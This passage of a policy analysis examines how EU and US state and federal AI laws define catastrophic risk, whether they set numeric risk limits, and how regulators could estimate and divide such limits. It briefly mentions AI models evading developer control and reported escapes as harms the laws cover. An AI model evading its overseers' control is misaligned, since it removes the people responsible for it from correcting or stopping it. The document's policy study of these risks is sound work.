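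The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt it. If those experts are right, a company's promise not to continue developing an unacceptable model would be hard to enforce until the model was on the market.

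### Whether the office has enough people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September the AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times figure quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

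Forty people are probably enough to challenge what companies write. SaferAI needed four to grade 12 frameworks. If ten companies each released three models a year, with four compulsory risks per model, there would be 120 decisions to review. If half the unit reviewed them, each reviewer would have six a year and could spend about seven weeks on each. That is long enough to read a justification closely, question the safety margin and ask for missing evidence. The code helps by requiring companies to describe the conditions under which their justification would fail, and to supply at least five random samples from each relevant test.

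The short time before release is a bigger problem. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and then has five working days to send it to the office. Officials could therefore receive a company's first framework only a week before release.

Checking whether the evidence is true would take far more people, because officials would have to repeat tests, look for abilities the company had missed and try to defeat its filters. GovAI found that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats, so officials cannot simply apply one company's results to another. An open letter from civil society groups and researchers, reported by Uuk, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

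The office has begun to look for outside help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. It also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to seek experts' advice on "embedded evaluations" of models. With better testing, the office would learn what a model can do, but it would still need a standard for deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It could start by using its power to demand information and asking each company what yearly probability of 1,000 deaths it would accept.

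## US AI laws and bills: how large a catastrophe must be to count

The EU's code lets companies decide how severe a harm they will accept. California, New York and Illinois also let companies set their own limits. Each state's law specifies how large a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability for one.

### The shared definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a page from a database of AI laws, "catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things:

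- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's definition almost word for word and excludes falls in share prices from the $1 billion. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, with definitions and thresholds that closely match those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law is already in force, and the other two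 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The California and New York laws use the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability, and they define neither word. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial ones. Judges might borrow from securities law, where the Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and magnitude. Courts could then decide individual cases, but developers still would not know in advance how much risk is too much.

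Legislators reconsidered how severe a catastrophe must be to count. An earlier version of SB 53 covered risks that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final death threshold is close to the 50 deaths HSE uses for major industrial accidents, but HSE also set a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

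The definition leaves out some large harms. Because the damage must come from a single incident, six separate attacks that cost $200 million each would not count. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades someone's control, so a $5 billion attack on a power grid would apparently not count if a criminal used a model to write the malicious code and supervised it throughout. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

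### Two models and the same catastrophe

Suppose two models could each carry out an unsupervised cyberattack that kills 60 people and costs $20 billion. The chance is 1 in 100 a year for model A and 1 in a million for model B. Over ten years, A would have about a 10% chance of causing the disaster and B a 1 in 100,000 chance. If HSE's criterion for industrial accidents applied, A's risk would be 50 times the limit and B's would be 1/200 of it.

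In California and New York, A's risk would almost certainly be material, while B's might not be. If A's developer has over $500 million in annual revenue, it would therefore have to publish a safety framework that addresses the risk and describes its capability thresholds and safeguards. It would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it released the model. A frontier developer of any size would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York.

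However, neither state sets a level of risk at which the developer must hold the model back. If A's developer had written a framework that allowed the release, followed it and described the risk honestly, it could release A lawfully. The law firm Akerman reads the Illinois law, SB 315, the same way and compares it to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. The comparison shows a weakness in all three laws, because a catastrophe could kill people who never bought or used the model.

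New York's legislature passed a stricter version of its law in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That version set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" either, but it would have given the state grounds to challenge the release of A. The 2026 amendment replaced the article containing this ban with one modelled on California's law.

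The current rules can penalise the more careful company. Suppose B's developer promises to withhold any model with a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10 million, while A's developer promises only "appropriate safeguards". If both release their models, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from B's developer for a first violation, because it has broken its own framework. Although A is 10,000 times more dangerous, its developer has probably committed no violation.

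The ban on misleading statements similarly discourages companies from publishing numerical risk estimates. If a company's own staff estimate a risk at 1 in 100, a prosecutor could prove that a published figure of 1 in a million is false, but it would be much harder to prove that calling the risk "low" is misleading. Both states protect reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer would still advise against publishing a number.

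### When Washington could block a model

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

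Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The bill defined a catastrophe as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Test for blocking a model | Likely result if nobody can tell whether a model is A or B |
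|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | The model fails government-set standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Depends on how the government writes the standards |
| MONITOR Act | The model lacks the approval it needs for release | The model waits |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government judges the model dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards | The developer can release it unless the government intervenes |
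| Anthropic's bill | The government shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release it |

The last column matters because estimates of AI risk are uncertain. A regulator will rarely know whether it is dealing with A or B, so the outcome depends largely on who has to prove what. The developer bears the consequences of that uncertainty under a licensing system, while the public bears them under Anthropic's bill.

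#### Weighing benefits against risk

The July 2026 version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came closest to defining an acceptable risk. It called safeguards acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The state laws don't include probability in their tests. The bill also covered help with cyber weapons, which would close the gap for attacks that a person supervises.

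But this kind of test sets no upper limit on risk. Model A's expected damage is 1/100 × $20 billion, or $200 million a year. Valuing each of the 60 deaths at $10 million adds only $6 million a year. If A brought its users and owners $5 billion a year in benefits, it would pass easily, despite a 1-in-100 chance each year of a disaster. HSE's approach would rule out a risk that high whatever the benefits, unless the circumstances were exceptional. An assessor could give extra weight to disasters, but the definition doesn't require it.

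#### What "imminent" means

An imminence test is even harder for the government to meet. In any given week, A has about a 1 in 5,200 chance of causing its disaster. Few judges would call that imminent in the ordinary sense of the word, so A would probably stay on the market along with B. Although the test suits an attack already under way, it is a poor fit for a danger that is small in any one week but adds up over years.

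The July FRONTIER Act defined "imminent catastrophic risk" more loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so A arguably presents an imminent one from the day of its release. A company's lawyers would argue that "imminent" must add something, and that Congress meant a disaster about to happen. Legislators could avoid this argument by replacing "imminent" with a probability over a set period, such as a chance above 1 in 10,000 within the next year.

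In California and New York, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The July FRONTIER Act dropped that condition, so a company would have had to report an escape that hurt nobody. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objected that the government could see a lot and still act only on large events. A regulator that receives ten reports of escapes in a year has good evidence that a worse one is possible, and should be able to act on it before 50 people are hurt.

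### The arguments over federal power

Supporters of stronger powers argue that companies should not set their own limits. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), her office's announcement of the SAFE AI Act. She described the act's emergency power as targeted at models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, put more weight on clear rules, outside checks and states' freedom to add their own safeguards.

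In September 2026, groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter to Senate leaders calling for the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), did not propose a level of acceptable risk. Standards set by the government could still use terms as vague as "material".

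Senate negotiators were already working on another draft, which would have given AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a step the groups behind the letter opposed. A duty of care normally requires reasonable precautions, so courts would probably have had to decide, after someone had been harmed, how much risk was reasonable.

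The best argument for a demanding test is that officials who can block any model they find unacceptable could use that power to punish a company for political reasons. A court hearing makes that harder. Safety advocates replied that Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill then before Congress. A compromise would let officials halt a model at once but require them to justify the order to a judge within days, so the public would not be exposed to the risk during the court case.

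Companies also have reason to want a clear limit, because a published tolerance would let them estimate, before training a model, whether they could sell it. Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to releases. In August 2026, senators had asked the administration what process and standards it used to decide that a model was risky enough to restrict. Their letter argued that clear standards would strengthen national security because companies would keep building trusted American models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

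Hashim and colleagues considered SAFE the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, while the emergency power would begin almost immediately. In the meantime, officials could stop a model without a published standard for when to do so.

A new regulator might also lack the people to apply a standard. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* listed the duties the July bill would give one office, which would write rules, license private verifiers, review incident reports, collect fees and advise the commerce secretary on emergency orders. An office that busy would probably rely heavily on what companies and their verifiers told it.

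### What outside auditors can check

Critics of California's law complained that nobody would routinely check whether companies followed their own frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Illinois has partly answered this complaint. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

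The auditors will compare a company's conduct with its own promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model on 100 hacking exercises, and to hold back any model that completes more than half until the head of security approves its safeguards. An auditor can check whether the company did so from the test logs, the release date and the approval, without taking a view on AI risk. If a model completed 55 exercises and went on sale two days before the approval, the company broke its promise.

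The auditor cannot say whether 50 exercises was a sensible threshold, or whether the approved model is more like A or B. Next year the company could raise the threshold to 60, publish its reasons and pass the audit with a model that would have failed under the old threshold. The audit would give the state reliable evidence that the company did what it promised, but not that the promise was strict enough.

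New York may be able to narrow this gap without a new law. The office that administers the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask each large developer for the highest yearly probability of a defined catastrophe that the developer would accept, its current estimate of that probability, and the evidence for the estimate. An auditor could check whether the estimate was below the company's limit and whether staff had ignored contrary evidence. Developers might argue in court that such a rule goes beyond what the legislature intended.

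The July FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have needed an assessment by a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would have had the harder job of judging whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the benefits to outweigh the risk.

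Each verifier would have proposed its own tests and measures for officials to approve. One might have accepted a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, while another insisted on 1 in 100,000. If companies could choose between them, the more lenient one would attract more business. To prevent this, the bill would have required verifiers to be independent of the industry, and officials to revoke the licence of any verifier whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But a verifier could approve models like A for decades before a disaster revealed its mistake.

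Auditors also lack good methods for judging how dangerous a model is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the evaluations and audits in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on methods that do not yet exist. The problem is less serious for Illinois, because a compliance auditor mainly needs records and honest answers from staff.

Some audits may begin before any of these rules apply. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors will measure the companies against minimum standards for internal controls, which are due a month later, on 31 January 2027.

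Standards for internal controls would probably cover things like who can approve a release and how staff report a danger. These are worth auditing, since a company that cannot say who approved a model is unlikely to know much about its risks. But an auditor could not use the standards to determine how large a chance of catastrophe the person approving the release may accept.

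## Proposals for numeric limits on catastrophic AI harm

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws of California, New York and Illinois set a maximum yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, held in France in February 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Six months after the French summit, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Researchers have proposed several ways to set a limit, but few have suggested an actual number.

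### From a limit on harm to a limit on abilities

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a regulator, or a company until a regulator acts, first set the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. Analysts would then trace the steps by which a model could lead to that harm and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. Companies would base most decisions on this threshold because they can test what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a disaster.

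Campos and colleagues add safeguards to the calculation. In their scheme, fixing any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack with a model's help, and that without safeguards each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. On average, one attack would succeed every five years. If the tolerance is one successful attack per 1,000 years, safeguards must stop 99.5% of the attempts. If the best available safeguards stop only 95%, the developer must hold back any model that would give each attacker who gets past them more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of success.

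A limit on harm also lets a regulator treat different dangers equally. Without one, a company might set thresholds for hacking and for biological risks that look equally cautious but allow very different numbers of deaths. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that commits to a limit in advance will find it harder to declare a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate.

They do not want the limit alone to determine whether a model is released while risk estimates are so unreliable. Exceeding it might oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. A company could keep a capability threshold that seemed to allow too much risk if the capability was very beneficial or there was good reason to doubt the risk estimate. This flexibility is sensible, but a company that wants to release a model can usually find a reason to doubt an unfavourable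 estimate, so the regulator should decide when to make an exception.

### Tiers of risk and intolerable outcomes

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the conclusions of an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes sorting models into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with its own safeguards. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. The percentages only show the format, since the example does not define "serious" or specify a time period.

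Each tier would have a buffer, so a borderline model would go in the stricter tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements are less accurate and where the danger is greater. If the "dangerous" tier began at 1 in 1,000 a year and estimates could be wrong by a factor of five, a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 5,000 a year would go in that tier.

Caputo and colleagues consider two ways to choose safeguards. Under a "risk budget", a company could use any combination that brought the risk down to an acceptable level, which would reward it for finding cheaper methods. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier, such as strong protection against model theft, whatever they cost. This may suit a period when nobody can reliably measure how well safeguards work. If attackers can remove or get around the safeguards, a very capable model might belong in the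 unacceptable tier whatever its developer does.

They suggest starting with cybersecurity when using numbers. Organisations already record many attacks, and AI will probably cause small cyber incidents before large ones, which would give analysts some data. For loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary enormously, they would rely more on descriptions of scenarios.

Raman and colleagues cover a wider range of harms, including mass discrimination and an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They worry that a narrow focus on future catastrophes distracts from harm AI is already doing. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, but choose not to draw red lines or give definitive probabilities. Their concern is a good reason to have more than one limit. A change in a society's values cannot be measured on the same scale as deaths, so a regulator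 could set a numeric limit for mass deaths and judge the other harms separately.

### Borrowing a number from other industries

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and firms have to show that they meet it. The level varies between agencies. For example, France's limit on reactor failure is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the US guideline.

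Limits on large accidents vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official criteria for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British standard for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly chance of 1 in a million, while a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels allows only 1 in 100 billion. An AI regulator that copied its limit from another industry could therefore justify either number, even though they differ by a factor of 100,000.

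None of these standards was written for an event that kills everyone, so a regulator would have to extend one. HSE's criterion, based on the Canvey Island study, is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion is

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion a year

The Dutch nuclear regulator's rule falls with the square of the number of deaths. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year divided by *N*². For eight billion deaths, *N* is 800 million, so the limit is

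1/100,000 ÷ 800,000,000² = 1 in 64 sextillion a year

A sextillion is 1 followed by 21 zeros.

| Deaths in one event | HSE's criterion, extended in proportion | Dutch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 quadrillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 sextillion |

The Dutch limit is 500 times stricter at 50 deaths and 80 billion times stricter at eight billion deaths. Almost all of that difference comes from the slope, which the Dutch regulator chose with reactor accidents in mind.

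Historical experience could not confirm either number. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only a natural extinction risk above about 1 in 100,000 a year. The proportional limit is eight million times stricter than that bound.

#### Russell's limit on extinction

In an interview quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that the acceptable chance of human extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. He based this range on an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million a year. He concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

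Russell's limit is 800 to 8,000 times looser than the proportional one. He requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, although it would kill vastly more people. But the meltdown limit he starts from is much stricter than the US regulator's guideline for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. Applying his factor of 10 to 100 to that guideline would give an extinction limit of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

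His number is therefore better understood as a judgement about how careful to be than as a consequence of nuclear regulation. The judgement is not extreme. At 1 in 100 million a year, each person's risk of dying this way would be a hundredth of the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

### Why the arithmetic may not settle the limit

HSE's criterion applies to a single industrial activity, whose benefits are limited. If AI brought as much benefit as 10,000 chemical plants, and the tolerable risk rose by the same factor, the proportional limit would be 1 in 80 million a year, close to the looser end of Russell's range. Shipping regulators made a formal calculation of this kind when they worked out how much risk of death society accepts in aviation for a given amount of revenue and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because companies'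 revenue would not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

A regulator could instead compare lives saved with lives lost. Suppose AI led to medical advances that saved a million lives a year. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 8,000 would cause a million deaths a year on average, so a regulator that compared only these totals would accept any risk below that. Over a century, a risk at that level would add up to about a 1.2% chance of extinction. But refusing the risk usually delays the medical advances rather than preventing them. A one-year delay would lead to a million deaths, so by the same count it would be worthwhile if it reduced the overall chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000.

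Caputo and colleagues want regulators to consider benefits eventually, but they think nobody can yet measure the benefits well enough to compare them with the risks. Until someone can, they think the tiers should focus on harm.

#### Consent

HSE's ceiling is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, partly because the public has not chosen the risk. Russell has made a similar complaint about AI, warning that technology companies are gambling with human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). If one country set its own limit, most of the people exposed would have no vote there. A country of 60 million has less than 1% of the world's population, but it would be deciding for everyone.

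Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, since it would also rule out aviation, which endangers people on the ground. Lack of consent is a reason for a stricter limit and for wide consultation, but it does not determine how much stricter the limit should be.

#### Irreversible harm and future generations

Regulators usually learn from accidents. Behrens and Özcan give the example of the Teton Dam, which failed in 1976, two years before the United States introduced its first safety guidelines for federally owned dams. But nobody could tighten a limit after human extinction. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for irreversible harm, so the limit on the chance of extinction should probably be lower than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

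Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If a regulator counted 800 billion of them as well as the people alive today, the proportional limit would tighten from 1 in 800 billion to about 1 in 80 trillion a year. Some philosophers deny that never existing harms anyone, and on their view the limit would not change. Rules for chemical plants and reactors do not address this question, because the accidents they cover would not end humanity.

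### Limiting only the risk that AI adds

Where a danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk, the amount that AI adds. Criminals were attacking hospitals' computers long before chatbots existed, for example, so it would be odd to hold AI developers responsible for all such attacks. They would express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a model escaping human control, the limit would cover the whole risk.

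*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is also easier to measure. Testers can compare volunteers who use a model with volunteers who use only a search engine, without knowing how many terrorists there are.

Whether a model stays within a limit on added risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. A post-AI baseline rises with each release, so small increases can pass one after another while the total grows. If each new generation added 0.6 percentage points of risk and the limit were one point, the second generation would fail against a pre-AI baseline because the total increase would be 1.2 points.

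#### Comparing models with competitors' models

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models added beyond that of competitors' models. The reasoning is that if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards cost money without making anyone safer.

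Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if terrorists know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The argument fails for accidents such as bad medical advice, which become more common as more people use unsafe models. It also fails for loss of control, since a second model with a 1% chance of escaping would roughly double the total risk. They doubt an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

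OpenAI's 2025 framework set conditions on such comparisons. The company would have to confirm that a competitor had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, announce any change to its own safeguards, and keep those safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions would at least stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer.

European transport regulators also use a relative standard that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. This standard suits transport better than AI because a new train often replaces an old one. A new AI model adds to the models already in use, especially those that people have downloaded and can keep running.

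#### When the added risks do not add up

*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, objects to using marginal risk to excuse dangerous projects. It argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, the risk from any one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disputed this with an example of three developers whose risks are independent and 80% each.

In that example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it is still 96%, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points and all three would pass a five-point limit. If each risk were 1%, the total would be just under 3% and each developer would add nearly one point, as the post assumes. Marginal risk is therefore most misleading when several developers are each very dangerous.

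### Sharing a limit among companies and models

Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. To enforce a total, somebody has to divide it. Suppose a government allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, that AI contributes to an event that kills 1,000 or more people. It might divide the limit like this:

| Purpose | Share of the yearly limit, in chances per million |
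|---|---|
| Safety margin for mistakes in the estimates | 20 |
| Models that are already free to download | 20 |
| Companies that enter the market later | 10 |
| Five existing companies, with 10 each | 50 |

A company with two models could limit each to a risk of 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000, which is one-twentieth of the national limit.

A sixth company could use the share reserved for newcomers, but a seventh would need the others to give up some of theirs. The share for downloadable models would be even harder to manage, because developers cannot recall them, so each release would use up part of the limit more or less permanently.

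Equal shares would seem unfair to a company with most of the users, while shares based on current use would protect the largest companies from competition. A government could auction the shares, but it would then be selling permission to endanger the public.

Adding up the models' risks overestimates the total risk if some of them would fail in the same event. But the sum could also be too low, because attackers can combine models that are each safe alone. The regulator would have to count that joint risk against someone's share of the limit.

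#### Combining different kinds of harm

A company would also have to divide its share among dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a toxic risk of 60 in a million and the other two risks at 10 each would have failed the old rules but would pass the new limit, with a total of 80.

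There is no agreed method for combining the different risks from AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI's harms range from deaths to violations of rights, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Combining risks is easiest when the harms can all be counted in deaths.

A national limit also does not directly bind foreign developers, whose models could cause deaths anywhere. A worldwide limit would require governments to agree on each country's share, and countries with large AI industries would probably ask for larger shares.

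### Who may choose the number

Most of these proposals give the decision to public authorities. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice and say regulators also have better incentives than companies. Caputo and colleagues would leave the choice to governments and public deliberation, but they accept that companies are well placed to do much of the assessment because companies know their own models best. Governments know more about terrorist groups and other attackers, so neither companies nor governments could estimate the risk well alone.

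Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want each company to state its own risk tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The stated tolerances might be startlingly high, since the heads of Anthropic and Google have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and 10%, and their companies are still building more powerful models. The companies could repeat the marginal-risk argument that the danger would be just as great if they stopped, but every other developer could say the same.

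There seems to be little direct evidence of what yearly risk the public would accept from AI. HSE used the risks that people already take as a guide, but these are weak evidence of what extinction risk people would accept, because drivers choose to drive and a car crash cannot kill everyone. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected, and other researchers have proposed panels that bring together different groups.

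A public panel's choice of limit would probably depend on how the question was put, as the answers did in New Zealand's focus groups on banking crises. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of human extinction, which may sound small, is also about a 1% chance over a century and an average of 800,000 deaths a year. The panel should see all three descriptions before choosing.

### Whether a number hides a political choice

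One objection to any numeric limit is that it makes a political decision look like a scientific result. To set a limit of 1 in 100 million, a regulator has to decide how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones, whether future people count and how much benefit justifies a risk. People who see only the number might not notice judgements they would reject. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

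Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model. According to Campos and colleagues, a company's choice of safeguards now implies how much risk it tolerates, but most outsiders cannot work out that level from the safeguards. A company that calls a risk "acceptable" has weighed other people's lives against the benefits of its model, but nobody else can tell what value it put on those lives.

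The reply is convincing only if the regulator publishes its reasoning along with the number. It could explain, for example, that it reached 1 in 80 million by extending HSE's criterion in proportion to deaths, counting only people alive today, and multiplying the result by 10,000 to allow for AI's benefits. Critics could then challenge specific steps, such as the exclusion of future generations or the allowance for benefits.

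## Estimating AI risk well enough to compare it with a limit

A regulator that adopts a numeric limit needs an estimate of the risk to compare with it. Nuclear engineers make such estimates using event and fault trees, along with decades of records on pumps and valves. AI has no comparable records, so researchers break a possible disaster into steps and ask experts about each one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the estimates with limits they have already set.

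### How an AI risk model works

Murray and other researchers at SaferAI, which also graded companies' safety frameworks, describe a method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts choose a scenario by combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. They then estimate the yearly damage without AI:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

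Next, experts estimate how each of these would change if the attackers had an AI model that could complete a particular test task and every easier one. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Analysts can then use a new model's test scores to estimate its risk without consulting the experts again.

The chance of success is itself the product of several steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a gang of about ten people locks a smaller company's computers and demands a ransom. Without AI, they put the gang's chance of breaking in at 60%. Each later figure assumes that the previous step worked: 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining an administrator's powers, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for locking the computers.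 The chance of completing all five steps is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 10.9%

If AI raised each figure by only five percentage points, the total would rise to 16%, an increase of almost half.

The researchers represent all this as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Here, arrows lead from the AI model's test scores to each step and from each step to the next. For every quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. A computer draws a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times with different experts. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

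The team also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, although the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of data.

### How uncertainty in each step widens the total

In the example below, the ranges for gangs and attempts come from the ransomware model, and the other two are invented. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The last column shows the width of the combined range, measured as its high end divided by its low end, after each quantity is included.

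| Quantity | Low | High | Width of the combined range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 500 | 63 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 20% | 79 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $2.5 million | 228 |

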